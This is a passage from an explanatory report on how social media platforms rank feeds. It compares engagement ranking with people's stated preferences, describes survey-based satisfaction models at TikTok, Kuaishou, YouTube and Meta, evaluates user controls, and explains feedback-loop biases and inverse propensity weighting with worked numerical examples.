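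Overall, participants wanted the tweets in the engagement timeline slightly more than those in the chronological one, but they wanted the political tweets that the algorithm selected less than those they would have seen in chronological order. Twitter's randomised experiments had found that the engagement timeline made people spend more time on the platform, so the timeline that increased time spent also selected political tweets that participants wanted less. For the rest of the feed, the audit gives little reason to think that engagement ranking served people worse than a chronological list.

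The anger finding doesn't depend entirely on how the participants read the tweets, because GPT-4, a language model, gave qualitatively similar results when the researchers asked it the same questions. A separate audit, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023), also found that Twitter amplified emotionally charged and toxic tweets.

The audit's participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall. In the audit, 53% were between 18 and 34, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43% in the survey.

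Immorlica and colleagues used the same data to test their prediction that tricks and quality go together. They treated an angry tone as the trick and the number of likes as the quality. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the engagement timeline and 0.09 in the chronological one, and close to zero for non-political tweets in chronological order. The test is also ambiguous because likes are a form of engagement, so anger may attract likes even if angry authors don't write better posts.

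### Ranking by what people ask for

Milli and colleagues then simulated a timeline based on people's answers. They pooled each participant's roughly twenty tweets and scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted such tweets, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want them. The new timeline consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random.

Compared with the engagement timeline, this one had less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness, both in the tweets and in the readers. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost entirely because it removed tweets from the reader's political opponents, including attacks on the reader's own side. The share of political tweets that attacked the reader's opponents stayed about the same. The two timelines also didn't differ significantly in their effect on readers' views of either side.

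Giving people what they ask for could therefore show them more content they already agree with. The researchers contrast this with work on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who defined people's own groups by race or religion. In that work, ranking by engagement increased people's exposure to their own group, while ranking by stated preference reduced it. The difference may be because people regret favouring their own race or religion on impulse but stand by their preference for their own political side.

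The increased exposure to the reader's own side may also come from the small pool of tweets. The engagement algorithm had picked about half of the twenty, so there may have been few polite tweets from the other side to choose from. The researchers also tried breaking ties by choosing the less hostile tweets, which greatly reduced hostility towards opponents without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. This suggests that a platform could avoid much of the problem, but the whole simulation was exploratory, and nobody used the new timelines.

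### Some kinds of engagement fit people's values better

Some kinds of engagement, such as clicking, liking or replying, may be better evidence of what people value than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 715 American X users in September and October 2024. Participants reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, security and caring for others. A language model trained on human judgments then labelled the values expressed in posts from their feeds.

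The researchers compared these labels with each person's own values, using a correlation from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders). Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values that made X more likely to promote one of these posts into the "For You" feed correlated at −0.15 with people's own. For example, X's feed promoted posts about tradition and following rules, and demoted posts about caring and dependability.

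The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, the figures were −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans.

Likes and reposts fitted people's values much better than the promoted posts did. Replies did not.

| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People often reply to a post because they disagree with it. If a platform treats replies as a sign of interest, it may show people who argue with a post more posts they disagree with. Epstein and colleagues think this could explain the gap between the parties, because Democrats on X saw more posts that they disagreed with. They haven't tested this causally, and their data include only 961 actions by 149 people, few of them replies.

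Twitter's 2023 formula gave replies far more weight than likes. X has since narrowed that gap for most posts. If the weight on replies caused the mismatch between engagement and what people value, that mismatch may have shrunk since 2024, though the rest of the system has changed too.

### When young adults curate the news

Kim and colleagues studied the gap more closely in a much smaller group. Their final sample included 20 of the 48 people who started their online survey in October and December 2024. All 20 were Americans aged 19 to 24 who used social media for news.

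In the survey, participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react to them as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them, according to how much they wanted similar posts in an ideal feed. The reactions measured revealed preference and the coins stated preference. The researchers counted a gap between the two when someone engaged with low-quality news but gave that type of content at most one coin.

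Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but didn't engage with them significantly more. The study can't show how common this gap is, because the researchers wanted to interview people who had it and left out four who didn't.

For the interview, each participant chose one of three fictional users: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. Participants described the values that should guide this user's news feed, then built the feed from 15 posts, ranking some and discarding others. Afterwards they compared it with a feed that ranked the same posts by their total engagement on Facebook.

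The curated feeds resembled the engagement feed less than randomly ordered feeds did. Their top posts came from more trustworthy sources, as rated by NewsGuard, a company that scores the reliability of news sites. Participants generally found their own feeds more satisfying. They talked most about balance and accuracy, and least about relevance and entertainment.

Two participants wanted an educational, trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources were reliable, and ended up choosing attention-grabbing posts. Two others deliberately thought like a social media company and tried to keep the user on the site.

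The curated feeds mixed political sources about as much as the engagement feed did. Kim and colleagues conclude that ranking by stated preference needn't create echo chambers, which seems to contradict the simulation by Milli and colleagues. But the Twitter users said what they wanted to see themselves, whereas the young adults decided what someone else ought to see, while explaining their values to a researcher. Many people think that others should hear both sides of an argument but don't enjoy reading their opponents' posts.

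The posts also differed. Kim and colleagues deliberately collected posts from across the political spectrum, including some from established outlets such as CNN and Fox News, so participants could add opposing views without adding insults. The Twitter users' posts came from their own timelines, where much of the opposing material may have been hostile. The makeup of the sample may also have mattered, since 30% of the young adults were political independents.

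The engagement feed was also a weak baseline because it wasn't tailored to the fictional user's interests, unlike the personalised timelines in the Twitter audit. Some participants described it as one-sided even though its mix of sources was about as balanced as that of the curated feeds, so their impressions of diversity didn't always match the measurements.

### What ratings of posts miss

Ratings of individual posts can't show whether someone has seen too many of them. A person may want more cooking videos and still regret watching forty in a row. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, that regret comes from the length of the session, so a platform would have to ask users about the whole session.

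Rating each post separately also can't capture preferences about how posts fit together. One of the young adults, for example, placed Fox News and CNN next to each other so that the reader wouldn't get only one kind of content.

The Twitter survey required people to consider every tweet, including ones they would normally scroll past. It recorded their reactions immediately afterwards, so it can't show how long a worse opinion of political opponents lasts. Experiments that change people's live feeds for weeks or months are better suited to measuring that.

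Surveys of existing posts also can't show what creators would have made under a different ranking. The chronological timelines in the Twitter audit contained tweets by people who had spent years learning what the engagement algorithm rewarded, and participants may have discovered their accounts through that same algorithm. If the algorithm had already made both timelines angrier, comparing them would understate its total effect.

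## Can a platform predict satisfaction instead?

Milli and colleagues simulated a timeline of only tweets that participants had already rated, but a running platform has to rank items before anyone has rated them. Several platforms therefore survey a small sample of viewers and train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. They can then add the predicted answer to the ranking score, along with predicted clicks and likes.

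### From a few answers to a prediction for everyone

*USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes how TikTok surveys its users. After some videos, the app asks whether the person liked the video, disliked it or felt neither way. Another survey asks whether the video is suitable for TikTok, and people who object can pick a reason, such as sexual or violent content.

A neural network takes in data about the person and the video and predicts the chance of each answer. The ranking stage adds these predictions to the usual weighted sum:

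score = Σᵢ wᵢ · P(answerᵢ) + score from likes, follows and other actions

If "I don't like it" has a negative weight, a high predicted chance of that answer moves the video down.

Survey answers are very scarce. At Kuaishou, about 0.5% of video views come with a survey, and users click on fewer than 2% of those surveys (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). That is less than one answer for every 10,000 views.

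Some people are also much more likely than others to answer surveys. To correct for this, TikTok's engineers trained another model to predict the chance that someone who sees a survey will submit it. They weight each answer by one divided by that chance, so an answer from someone with a 2% chance of replying counts as 50 answers.

| | Keen to reply | Reluctant to reply |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys shown | 1,000 | 1,000 |
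| Answers | 100 | 20 |
| "I like it" answers | 80 | 10 |
| Weight of each answer | 10 | 50 |

Without weights, 90 of 120 answers are positive, or 75%. With weights, the share is

(80 × 10 + 10 × 50) / (100 × 10 + 20 × 50) = 1,300 / 2,000 = 65%

The correction assumes that people who reply feel the same as similar people who don't. Suppose only 30% of the reluctant group liked the video, but those who did were more than twice as likely to reply as those who didn't. The true share who liked it across both groups would be 55%, but the weighted answers would still give 65%. Weighting can fix this only if other data separates the viewers who liked the video from those who didn't.

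The timing of a survey also affects who can answer it. Kuaishou shows its survey only after someone has watched a video for seven seconds or reached the middle of it. By then people have seen enough to judge, but those who skip a video right away never get to rate it.

With so few answers, a network that learns from behaviour and surveys together will mostly learn about behaviour. Kuaishou's engineers therefore gave the survey its own small set of adjustable numbers. If *h* is the main model's internal description of a person and a video, and *c* is a correction learned from surveys, the two tasks use

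input for predicting behaviour = h + frozen(c)

input for predicting answers = frozen(h) + c

"Frozen" means that training on that task can't change that part. Each task can use what the other has learned without the billions of views overwriting the correction or the few survey answers destabilising the main model. Training also pushes the main model to rank videos that people called satisfying above those they called unsatisfying. When someone opens the app, Kuaishou ranks videos by the main model's score alone, so the survey affects the feed only through training.

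### YouTube's valued watch time

YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. Its measure of valued watch time counts watch time only when the viewer gives the video four or five stars. In a 2021 blog post, YouTube said that it also asks people why they gave a high or low rating, and that a model predicts the ratings of everyone who didn't answer. YouTube keeps some answers out of the training data and checks the predictions against them. This check shows how well the model predicts the ratings of people who answer surveys, but not how well it predicts what people who ignore them would have said.

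Valued watch time is close to the last column of the earlier three-video example, minutes watched times the share of viewers who were glad. If "glad" means giving at least four stars, a platform that ranked by valued watch time would show video C, the best of the three.

Counting only high ratings also discards information. Suppose one ten-minute video gets three stars from every viewer, while another gets five stars from 40% of viewers and one star from the rest. The second averages four valued minutes per view and the first none, even though most viewers disliked the second and its average rating is lower, at 2.6 stars. Length still matters, because 20 minutes at four stars count ten times as much as two minutes at five stars.

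YouTube also uses a person's ratings to interpret their other behaviour. If someone shares every video they watch, including those they give one or two stars, the system puts little weight on their shares. This improves on a formula that treats every share alike.

### Meta's question about interests

In January 2026, Meta described its User True Interest Survey (UTIS) model, which helps rank the short videos in Facebook Reels. Meta picks viewing sessions at random and asks viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and Meta weights the answers to correct for uneven sampling and response rates.

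Meta collects thousands of answers a day, far fewer than the records of behaviour that train its main ranking model, so its engineers added a small layer that only has to learn how to combine the main model's existing predictions with other data about the person and the video. For example, it might learn that a video is usually a poor match when the main model predicts a long view but almost no chance of a like. Meta reduces each answer to a yes or a no before training, and the layer outputs the chance of a yes.

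Videos with a high predicted match get a modest boost in the final ranking, and those with a low predicted match move down. Meta also uses the predictions to choose candidates and to train retrieval models, so that niche videos have a better chance of reaching the ranking stage.

Meta reports that the new model outperformed the rules it had previously used to guess people's interests, in a test on survey answers it had already collected. Precision, the share of videos marked as a match that viewers also called a match, rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. The model also found 66.1% of all the matches, up from 45.4%, and overall accuracy rose from 59.5% to 71.5%.

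Together, these figures imply that about 39% of the answers in the test were positive. Per 1,000 answers, that gives roughly the following counts.

| | Old rules | UTIS model |
|---|---|---|
| Videos marked as a match | 369 | 411 |
| Marked videos that viewers called a match | 178 | 260 |
| Matches missed | 215 | 133 |

The old rules were a weak baseline. Marking videos as matches at random would have given a precision of about 39%, and always guessing "no match" would have been right 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rules. The new model is clearly better, but viewers still disagreed with more than a third of the matches it marked.

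Meta then ran A/B tests with more than 10 million people. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and violations of its content rules fell by 0.34%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports that more people kept coming back, but its post doesn't include a figure for this or the length of the tests.

### Asking whether people will come back

*Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, also at Meta, asked people how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". The question covers returning to the app as well as wanting similar content. The survey could appear after any recommended video, including one the person had skipped.

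Between December 2024 and January 2025, the researchers collected 63,708 answers to this question in 18 countries. They asked separate samples two other questions, Meta's question about interests and "Was this video worth your time?" They then tested whether answers to each question helped predict if a person would watch videos on the platform the next day. The baseline model, which had no survey answers, already used 28 days of engagement history, same-day activity, reactions to the video and facts about the person.

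| Data used | Correct predictions, everyone | Correct predictions, people with little history |
|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| With "return for more posts like this" | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| With "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| With "match your interests" | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. For people with little history, an answer of "very likely" raised the predicted chance of a return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did. Only the person's activity on the same day had a larger effect.

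This question has an advantage over the others because it asks about what the model has to predict. But someone who already plans to open the app tomorrow may answer "very likely" after any decent video. The engagement history accounts for some of that habit but can't show what the person is planning, so the answers may reveal as much about the person's relationship with the app as about the video.

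For the live system, the researchers trained a model to predict the answer from the platform's existing predictions of behaviour, past engagement, negative feedback and facts about the content. Their ranking formula leaves most videos alone:

- If the predicted chance *p* of a positive answer is above 0.76, the score rises by a fixed amount α.
- If *p* is below 0.38, the score falls by β × (0.38 − *p*).
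- Between those limits, the score stays the same.

With invented values of α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, a video with *p* = 0.80 gains 0.1, one with *p* = 0.50 gains nothing, and one with *p* = 0.20 loses 0.09. The researchers set the upper limit so that, judging by the survey, about 80% of the boosted videos would deserve the boost.

A 14-day A/B test produced these changes, with 95% confidence intervals.

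| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 ± 0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169 ± 0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188 ± 0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36 ± 0.11 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6 ± 1.3 |

The paper labels these changes both as percentages and as percentage points, but only a percentage makes sense for sessions per user. An increase of 0.03% is three extra sessions in every 10,000, with an interval from almost none to about six. The fall in complaints is much larger and more certain.

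The preprint of *Retentive Relevance* (2025) called the improvements in engagement and retention "substantial", but the published abstract omits that word. Bakhshi and colleagues now state that their results cover only the next day and a 14-day test, and don't establish longer-term value to users.

### Why the prediction is still a proxy

Survey models help with one problem of the weighted sum, because the answers give some evidence of how much each action should count. If people who reply angrily to a video tend to say it wasn't worth their time, the model can learn to treat a predicted reply as a bad sign for videos of that kind.

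A model that predicts satisfaction still relies mainly on behaviour. Suppose two people watch the same late-night clips to the end, and one is glad while the other regrets it. If everything else on record is the same, the model has to make the same prediction for both. If 60% of such viewers are satisfied, it will predict 0.6 for each, which is correct on average but doesn't distinguish the satisfied viewer from the one who regrets watching.

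This limit is more serious because *Retentive Relevance* found that each engagement signal on its own revealed little about people's survey answers. The researchers take this as evidence that the survey captures something new, but their live system has to predict those answers largely from engagement. A combination of signals can reveal more than any single one, but the model can't predict any part of an answer that is unrelated to its inputs. The gain of five percentage points in predicting who returns came from people's actual answers, so predicted answers may help much less.

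The questions also measure different things, and none directly measures whether a video benefits the viewer. Someone trying to give up gambling could truthfully report that a betting video matches their interests and that they will probably come back. YouTube gives the example that people may be very satisfied with videos claiming the Earth is flat. For subjects such as news and science, it therefore uses human evaluators to judge the quality of information and train models that can override satisfaction.

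All these surveys also ask about one video at a time, so they can't measure regret about a whole session. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest asking users about whole sessions.

### Retention as the final judge

A platform that keeps only the changes that bring people back can end up optimizing for retention, even if it asks a good survey question. "Was this video worth your time?" seems closer to measuring benefit to the viewer than the other two questions in the Meta study, but it didn't help predict who would return. A company that picks survey questions by how well they predict retention would drop it.

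Retention is still a better goal than clicks in some ways. A misleading thumbnail can get a click but makes people less likely to trust the app later. Yu and colleagues report that the share of survey answers saying "I like it" correlates strongly with TikTok's number of daily users, so satisfaction and retention often rise and fall together.

However, people also return out of habit, because a notification arrives, or because their friends use the app. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, people return as long as they expect a visit to bring any net benefit, so they would return both to a feed worth 8 to them and to a harder-to-stop feed worth 2. Retention can therefore rule out a feed that people recognise as bad for them, but it can't identify the best one. People who misjudge how a visit will go may even keep returning to a feed that harms them. A system trained to maximise return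 visits in the long run may also change what people want, a risk discussed later with feedback loops.

Satisfaction and engagement rose together in a test at Kuaishou. Li and colleagues ran their survey-trained model for seven days in two parts of the platform. "Satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time rose by about 0.5% in both, and Kuaishou's seven-day retention measure by about 0.04%. The researchers interpret the longer viewing as a sign of sustained value to users, but this assumes that watch time reflects value, which is the assumption the survey was supposed to replace.

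They validated their survey in a similar way. People who said they were satisfied with a video had watched and reacted to it more than they usually did, and dissatisfied people had done so less than usual. Some agreement is reassuring, since answers unrelated to anything people do might be random taps. But the survey is useful mainly where it disagrees with behaviour, and this check can't show which is right when they disagree.

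### The platforms' reply

According to Search Engine Journal, Beaupré of YouTube said the company combines likes, dislikes and survey responses to understand how viewers "feel about the time they're spending" as well as what they do. A platform can reasonably defend this combination as an improvement on watch time alone, even if each signal has flaws.

They also argue that what is good for viewers is good for business. YouTube reports that when it demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months compared with having no limits. Bakhshi and colleagues go further and claim that this kind of ranking can resolve long-standing trade-offs between growth and responsibility.

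The platforms' best evidence is the fall in complaints, because complaining takes extra effort. Yu and colleagues found that after TikTok launched its survey model, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. Meta saw fewer reports as well. These results suggest that the models remove some videos people object to, but can't show whether people value what replaces them.

The claim that the trade-off has disappeared is much weaker. A company has good reason to launch changes that improve both satisfaction and retention, and to publish papers about them. If a change raised satisfaction but made people open the app less, outsiders would probably never hear of it. Published successes can show that a change can sometimes improve both, but not how often the two goals conflict or what the company does when they conflict.

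### The "Not interested" button

A platform can let people say whether they are satisfied instead of predicting it. YouTube's help page from January 2022 describes the "Not interested" button as a way for people to tell the company that a video or channel isn't what they wanted to see at that time.

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, tested this and other controls in August 2022. They ran 140 automated accounts, one of which failed. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, criticism of religion, the American political left, or the American political right. The topic's share of homepage recommendations rose sharply, for example from 11% to 37% for criticism of religion. The researchers then had each account repeat one strategy 40 times to try to remove the topic.

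| Strategy | Average change in the topic's share of the homepage |
|---|---|
| Click "Not interested" | −88% |
| Delete watched videos from the history | −77% |
| Click "Don't recommend channel" | −49% |
| Dislike watched videos | −45% |
| Watch neutral news instead | −38% |
| Dislike recommended videos | −30% |
| Only refresh the page | +32% |

The "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" buttons were the only strategies that significantly reduced all four topics. Blocking channels worked less well because YouTube replaced them with similar channels. No strategy significantly changed the recommendations shown beside a video. But the researchers always collected those recommendations beside the same video, which was on the unwanted topic, so related suggestions were to be expected.

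Automated accounts are also more consistent than people, because they clicked the same button repeatedly and never watched another video on the topic. Mozilla's 2022 study followed real users through a browser extension, and the people it surveyed and interviewed generally found YouTube's controls ineffective. As Liu and colleagues note, some of those users may have kept watching videos like the ones they had rejected. A person who clicks "Not interested" on celebrity gossip but still opens it when bored gives the system conflicting evidence.

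The researchers surveyed 300 American adults and adjusted the results to match YouTube's adult users in the country. They estimate that 44% didn't know about "Not interested", the best control, and almost 65% didn't know about "Don't recommend channel". Among those who knew about "Not interested" and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it, and they rated its effectiveness at 3.4 out of 5. "Don't recommend channel" got a higher rating, 4.1, although it had done worse in the audit. That may be because people can easily see that a blocked channel has gone but are less likely to notice similar videos from other channels.

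People also steer feeds through ordinary behaviour. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed users about apps such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart. Some did this deliberately to make their recommendations more varied or relevant. For example, someone might let a science video play to the end to get more like it. Long watch time can therefore reflect what a user wants to see next as well as their reaction to the current video.

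### Choosing topics on Instagram and Threads

On 10 December 2025, Instagram launched "Your Algorithm" in the United States. The control shows people the topics Instagram has inferred they like from what they have watched. They can ask for more or less of a topic, and their Reels recommendations adjust in real time, according to SpaceDaily's *Instagram users given new algorithm controls* (2025). Meta opened the feature to all English-language users in January 2026.

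In Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter who tried the control for personalizing Reels was surprised at how quickly the feed seemed to respond, but Instagram had labelled a skiing clip as snowboarding. People can't use the control to ask for fewer advertisements. Dataconomy reports that Meta plans to bring it to Instagram's Explore tab.

Threads, Meta's text-based app, lets people build custom feeds from chosen topics or accounts. Meta's *User Control* lists these feeds alongside "Your Algorithm" and "Dear Algo", which let people enter topics they want to see more or less of.

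Topics cover only part of what people may want. When someone asks for more cooking, the ranking still determines whether calm lessons or sensational kitchen disasters come first. They also can't use a list of topics to ask for a feed that is easier to stop watching.

Social Media Today predicts that most people won't use Instagram's control, even though they say they want more influence. The article gives no usage data, but YouTube's experience suggests that some people may also not know such controls exist. When a control has to be found and maintained, people who don't do so still get the default ranking.

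### Feeds built from what people ask for

With language models, people can now describe the feed they want in ordinary words, but they often leave out choices that turn out to matter. Someone who asks for "funny posts" may not have thought about how much sarcasm they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this the articulation gap and test whether an interview can close it.

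The researchers recruited 400 people, who each began by writing a description of the feed they wanted. A language model then interviewed some of them, chosen at random, about the feed's purpose, its topics and the kinds of post that would help or spoil it. The others received similar guidance but revised their descriptions alone. The system used the descriptions to select and rank real posts from Bluesky, a social network that allows custom feeds.

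Of the people who had the interview, 48% preferred the resulting feed to the one from their first description, 29% preferred the earlier feed and 23% had no preference. They also wanted more of the posts in the new feed and rejected fewer. Without the interview, preferences split almost evenly, so extra time and instructions alone don't explain the improvement. But the study compared only feeds that people had designed, so it doesn't show whether either would beat a feed ranked by engagement.

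BONSAI, built by El Malki and colleagues, gives people more direct control. A language model turns a person's description of what they want to see into a list of sources and rules, which the person can edit. The model then scores posts against those rules, and the person decides how much relevance, recency and popularity count in the ranking.

Fifteen Bluesky users tried BONSAI over several weeks. They found new material, filtered out irrelevant or toxic posts and felt more in control, but building a feed took more effort than they were used to, which some enjoyed and others found tiring. Their feedback suggested combining chosen and engagement-based feeds. This would save effort, but someone would again have to decide how much weight to give people's behaviour relative to what they asked for.

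## What goes wrong when a system learns from data it produced?

Whether a platform predicts clicks, minutes or survey answers, its model learns from a log of items that earlier models selected to show people. This causes a statistical problem even if nobody's tastes change. The log records how people reacted to the items they saw, in the positions where they saw them, but not how they would have reacted to other items or positions.

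### Exposure, position and popularity

*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) reviewed more than 180 papers on such problems and found that researchers often used the same term for different things. Three of the biases it defines matter most here.

Exposure bias arises because people can react only to items they come across. If someone hasn't clicked on a video, they may not want it or may never have seen it. A model that treats every missing click as dislike will underrate videos that earlier models rarely showed. The recommender only partly determines what people come across, since they also search, follow links from friends and hear about popular videos.

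Position bias is people's tendency to choose items placed higher, whatever their merit. Eye-tracking studies have found that people often look at only the first few results in a list. People may also trust the platform's ordering and overrate whatever it puts at the top.

Popularity bias means that a system recommends popular items more often than their popularity justifies. In most logs, a small share of items accounts for most interactions. A model trained on such a log tends to score these items too high and to treat rarely seen ones as unwanted. Its recommendations then produce the next log, where the popular items can have an even larger share of interactions.

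### Two items with the same click rate

Suppose two items, A and B, each have a true click rate of 10%. The platform first shows each item 20 times. By chance A gets three clicks and B gets one, so the system estimates a click rate of 15% for A and 5% for B. In each of the next ten rounds, it gives all 1,000 impressions to the item with the higher estimate, then updates its estimates. The table compares the expected result with that of a system that reserves 50 impressions in each round for B.

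| | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| After the first 20 impressions each | 3/20 = 15% | 1/20 = 5% |
| After ten rounds, always showing the higher estimate | 1,003/10,020 = 10.0% | 1/20 = 5% |
| After ten rounds, with 50 impressions per round for B | 953/9,520 = 10.0% | 51/520 = 9.8% |

A system that always shows the item with the highest estimate corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates. After A's lucky start, the system keeps showing A, and the new impressions correct its estimate. B's estimate stays too low after its unlucky start because the system doesn't show B and so collects no new data about it. A bigger log doesn't help if all the new rows are about A.

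The mistake loses no clicks here because the items are equally good. But an item with a true click rate of 15% would also get at most one click in its first 20 impressions about 18% of the time. If the system then dropped it in favour of A, the platform would lose 50 clicks in every 1,000 impressions.

### Weighting each record by its chance of existing

One correction gives more weight to impressions that the system was unlikely to produce. Each impression counts as one divided by its propensity, the probability that the system would show that item to that person. TikTok's engineers used the same idea to give more weight to people who rarely answer surveys. For a click rate, the formula is

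estimate = (1/N) × Σᵢ yᵢ/pᵢ

where *N* is the number of times the system could have shown the item. The sum runs over the times it did show the item. For each of these, yᵢ is 1 if the person clicked and 0 if not, and pᵢ is the propensity.

For example, suppose a system shows a cooking video mostly to keen cooks.

| | Keen cooks | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Propensity | 0.9 | 0.1 |
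| Impressions | 900 | 100 |
| True click rate | 20% | 5% |
| Clicks | 180 | 5 |
| Weighted clicks | 180/0.9 = 200 | 5/0.1 = 50 |

The raw click rate is 185 out of 1,000, or 18.5%. The weighted estimate is 250 out of 2,000, or 12.5%, which is the true average for all 2,000 people.

Inverse propensity weighting is a standard method for estimating the effects of medical treatments. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) applied it to recommenders in *Recommendations as Treatments*. They compared recommending an item to giving a patient a drug, since in both cases researchers see results only for the people who got the treatment.

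They tested the method on a complete set of film ratings, which they had filled in themselves so they knew the right answers. They then hid about 95% of the ratings, mostly the low ones, because people rarely rate films they dislike. They compared two flawed sets of predictions. The first predicted five stars for some one-star films, and the second predicted five stars for the same number of four-star films. The true average errors were 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second. Estimates from the visible ratings alone were 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse predictions look much better. The weighted estimates averaged 0.102 and 0.026, matching the true errors. A platform that tests a new model on its old log without such weights could choose the wrong model.

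Weighting also improved training. Schnabel and colleagues trained a model on more than 300,000 ratings of songs that people had chosen themselves, then tested it on ratings of randomly chosen songs. Weighting reduced the mean squared error from 1.891 to 0.989. In a smaller test with ratings of coats, it reduced the error from 1.202 to 1.093. But to estimate the propensities for the songs, the researchers needed a small sample of ratings of randomly chosen songs, which an ordinary log doesn't contain.

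The main drawback is that the estimate is unreliable when propensities are small. Suppose a system has 1,000 chances to show an item with a true click rate of 10%, and shows it 1% of the time. It will show the item about ten times and get about one click, which counts as 100 clicks. The estimate is 10% with one click, 0% with none, and 20% with two. It would be right on average over many logs, but the platform has only one, in which the estimate has about a 37% chance of being 0% and about a 26% chance of being 20% or more.

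Engineers can limit these swings by capping the weights, or by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of *N*, but both methods introduce some bias. Wrong propensities also bias the estimate. If the true propensity is 1% and the platform estimates it at 2%, each click counts half as much as it should, and the estimate averages 5% instead of 10%. In the simulations by Schnabel and colleagues, correcting with even poorly estimated propensities did no worse than not correcting at all.

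Inverse propensity weighting fails completely when a propensity is zero. In the two-item example, the system never shows B after the start, so there are no new records of B to weight. The method works only if the platform makes some of its choices at random.

### Adjusting for repeated retraining

Retraining a model many times complicates the problem, because each model affects the data for all later ones. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) points out that past data influences the next recommendation only through the model's current estimates of what people like. A platform can therefore weight each record by the probability that its latest model gave to that recommendation, which it knows because its own software made the choice.

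Many platforms never recommend the same item twice to the same person, so the probability drops to zero after the first time. Krauth and colleagues developed weights that allow for this. If the system recommends one item to one person at each step, the weight of a record is

W = M/(M − s) × [ (t − s) + (M − t)/(M − s + 1) × 1/p ]

Here *M* is the number of possible pairs of a person and an item, *s* is the step at which the system made the recommendation, *t* is the current step, and *p* is the probability of that recommendation at step *s*.

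Suppose there are 100 pairs, the system made the recommendation at step 10, and it is now at step 50. At step 10, 91 pairs were still available.

| How likely the recommendation was | p | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as likely as a random choice | 10/91 | 50 |
| As likely as a random choice | 1/91 | 100 |
| A tenth as likely as a random choice | 1/910 | 600 |

The least likely recommendation counts 12 times as much as the most likely one, compared with 100 times under plain inverse weighting. By step 100 all the weights would be equal, because the system would have recommended every pair, leaving no missing records to make up for.

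The researchers tested the adjustment only in simulations. In one, each of 3,000 simulated users received one of 1,000 items at every step, and the system was ten times as likely to pick an item it ranked in the top 100. The mean squared error was 2.001 without correction, 1.896 with the best earlier correction and 1.818 with the new adjustment, which is 9% lower than without correction. The adjustment also made predictions more accurate in two other simulated environments, but a model that learned from randomly chosen items usually did better. The adjustment made users' recommendations less alike in one of these two environments and more alike in the other.

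The method assumes that people's tastes stay the same, although Krauth and colleagues describe an extension for tastes that change. It also needs every pair to have some chance of being recommended at some point, so it can't help item B either unless the system sometimes chooses at random.

### Separating an item's position from its appeal

An item high on the page gets extra clicks because more people look at it. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Lessons on Optimizing Sponsored Products in eCommerce*, describe an earlier method that splits the chance of a click into two parts:

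P(click) = P(person sees that position) × P(click, if the person sees the item)

Suppose 90% of people see the top position and 30% see the fifth. If item A gets clicks on 9% of impressions at the top and item B on 6% in fifth place, then 10% of the people who see A click on it, compared with 20% of those who see B. B is more appealing, although it gets fewer clicks.

Kumthekar and colleagues addressed this kind of bias in YouTube's 2019 ranker, the network with several outputs described earlier, by adding a separate component to the main model. As Xue and colleagues summarise it, the effect of position is a term added to the main prediction:

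prediction in training = f(person, video) + b(position)

If videos at the top get more clicks than their content would explain, training can raise *b* for the top position instead of *f* for those videos. A platform ranks candidates before they have positions, so it can leave out *b* and sort them by *f*.

This correction needs little extra computing, but it depends on the same items appearing in different places. If item A is always first and item B is always fifth, you can't tell from the log whether A gets more clicks because of its position or because people prefer it. The multiplication formula also assumes that position no longer matters once someone has seen an item. That is wrong if people trust the platform's ordering and click on the top item partly because it is at the top.

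Xue and colleagues at Walmart used a simpler method for advertisements on the company's shopping site. They gave more weight to training records from lower positions, where clicks depend less on placement. In a 14-day live test, the click rate rose by 2.3% and the site showed 16% more distinct advertisements. They launched other changes at the same time, so the test doesn't show how much the position weights contributed.

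None of these methods helps an item that the system doesn't show at all.

### Learning from what people find on their own

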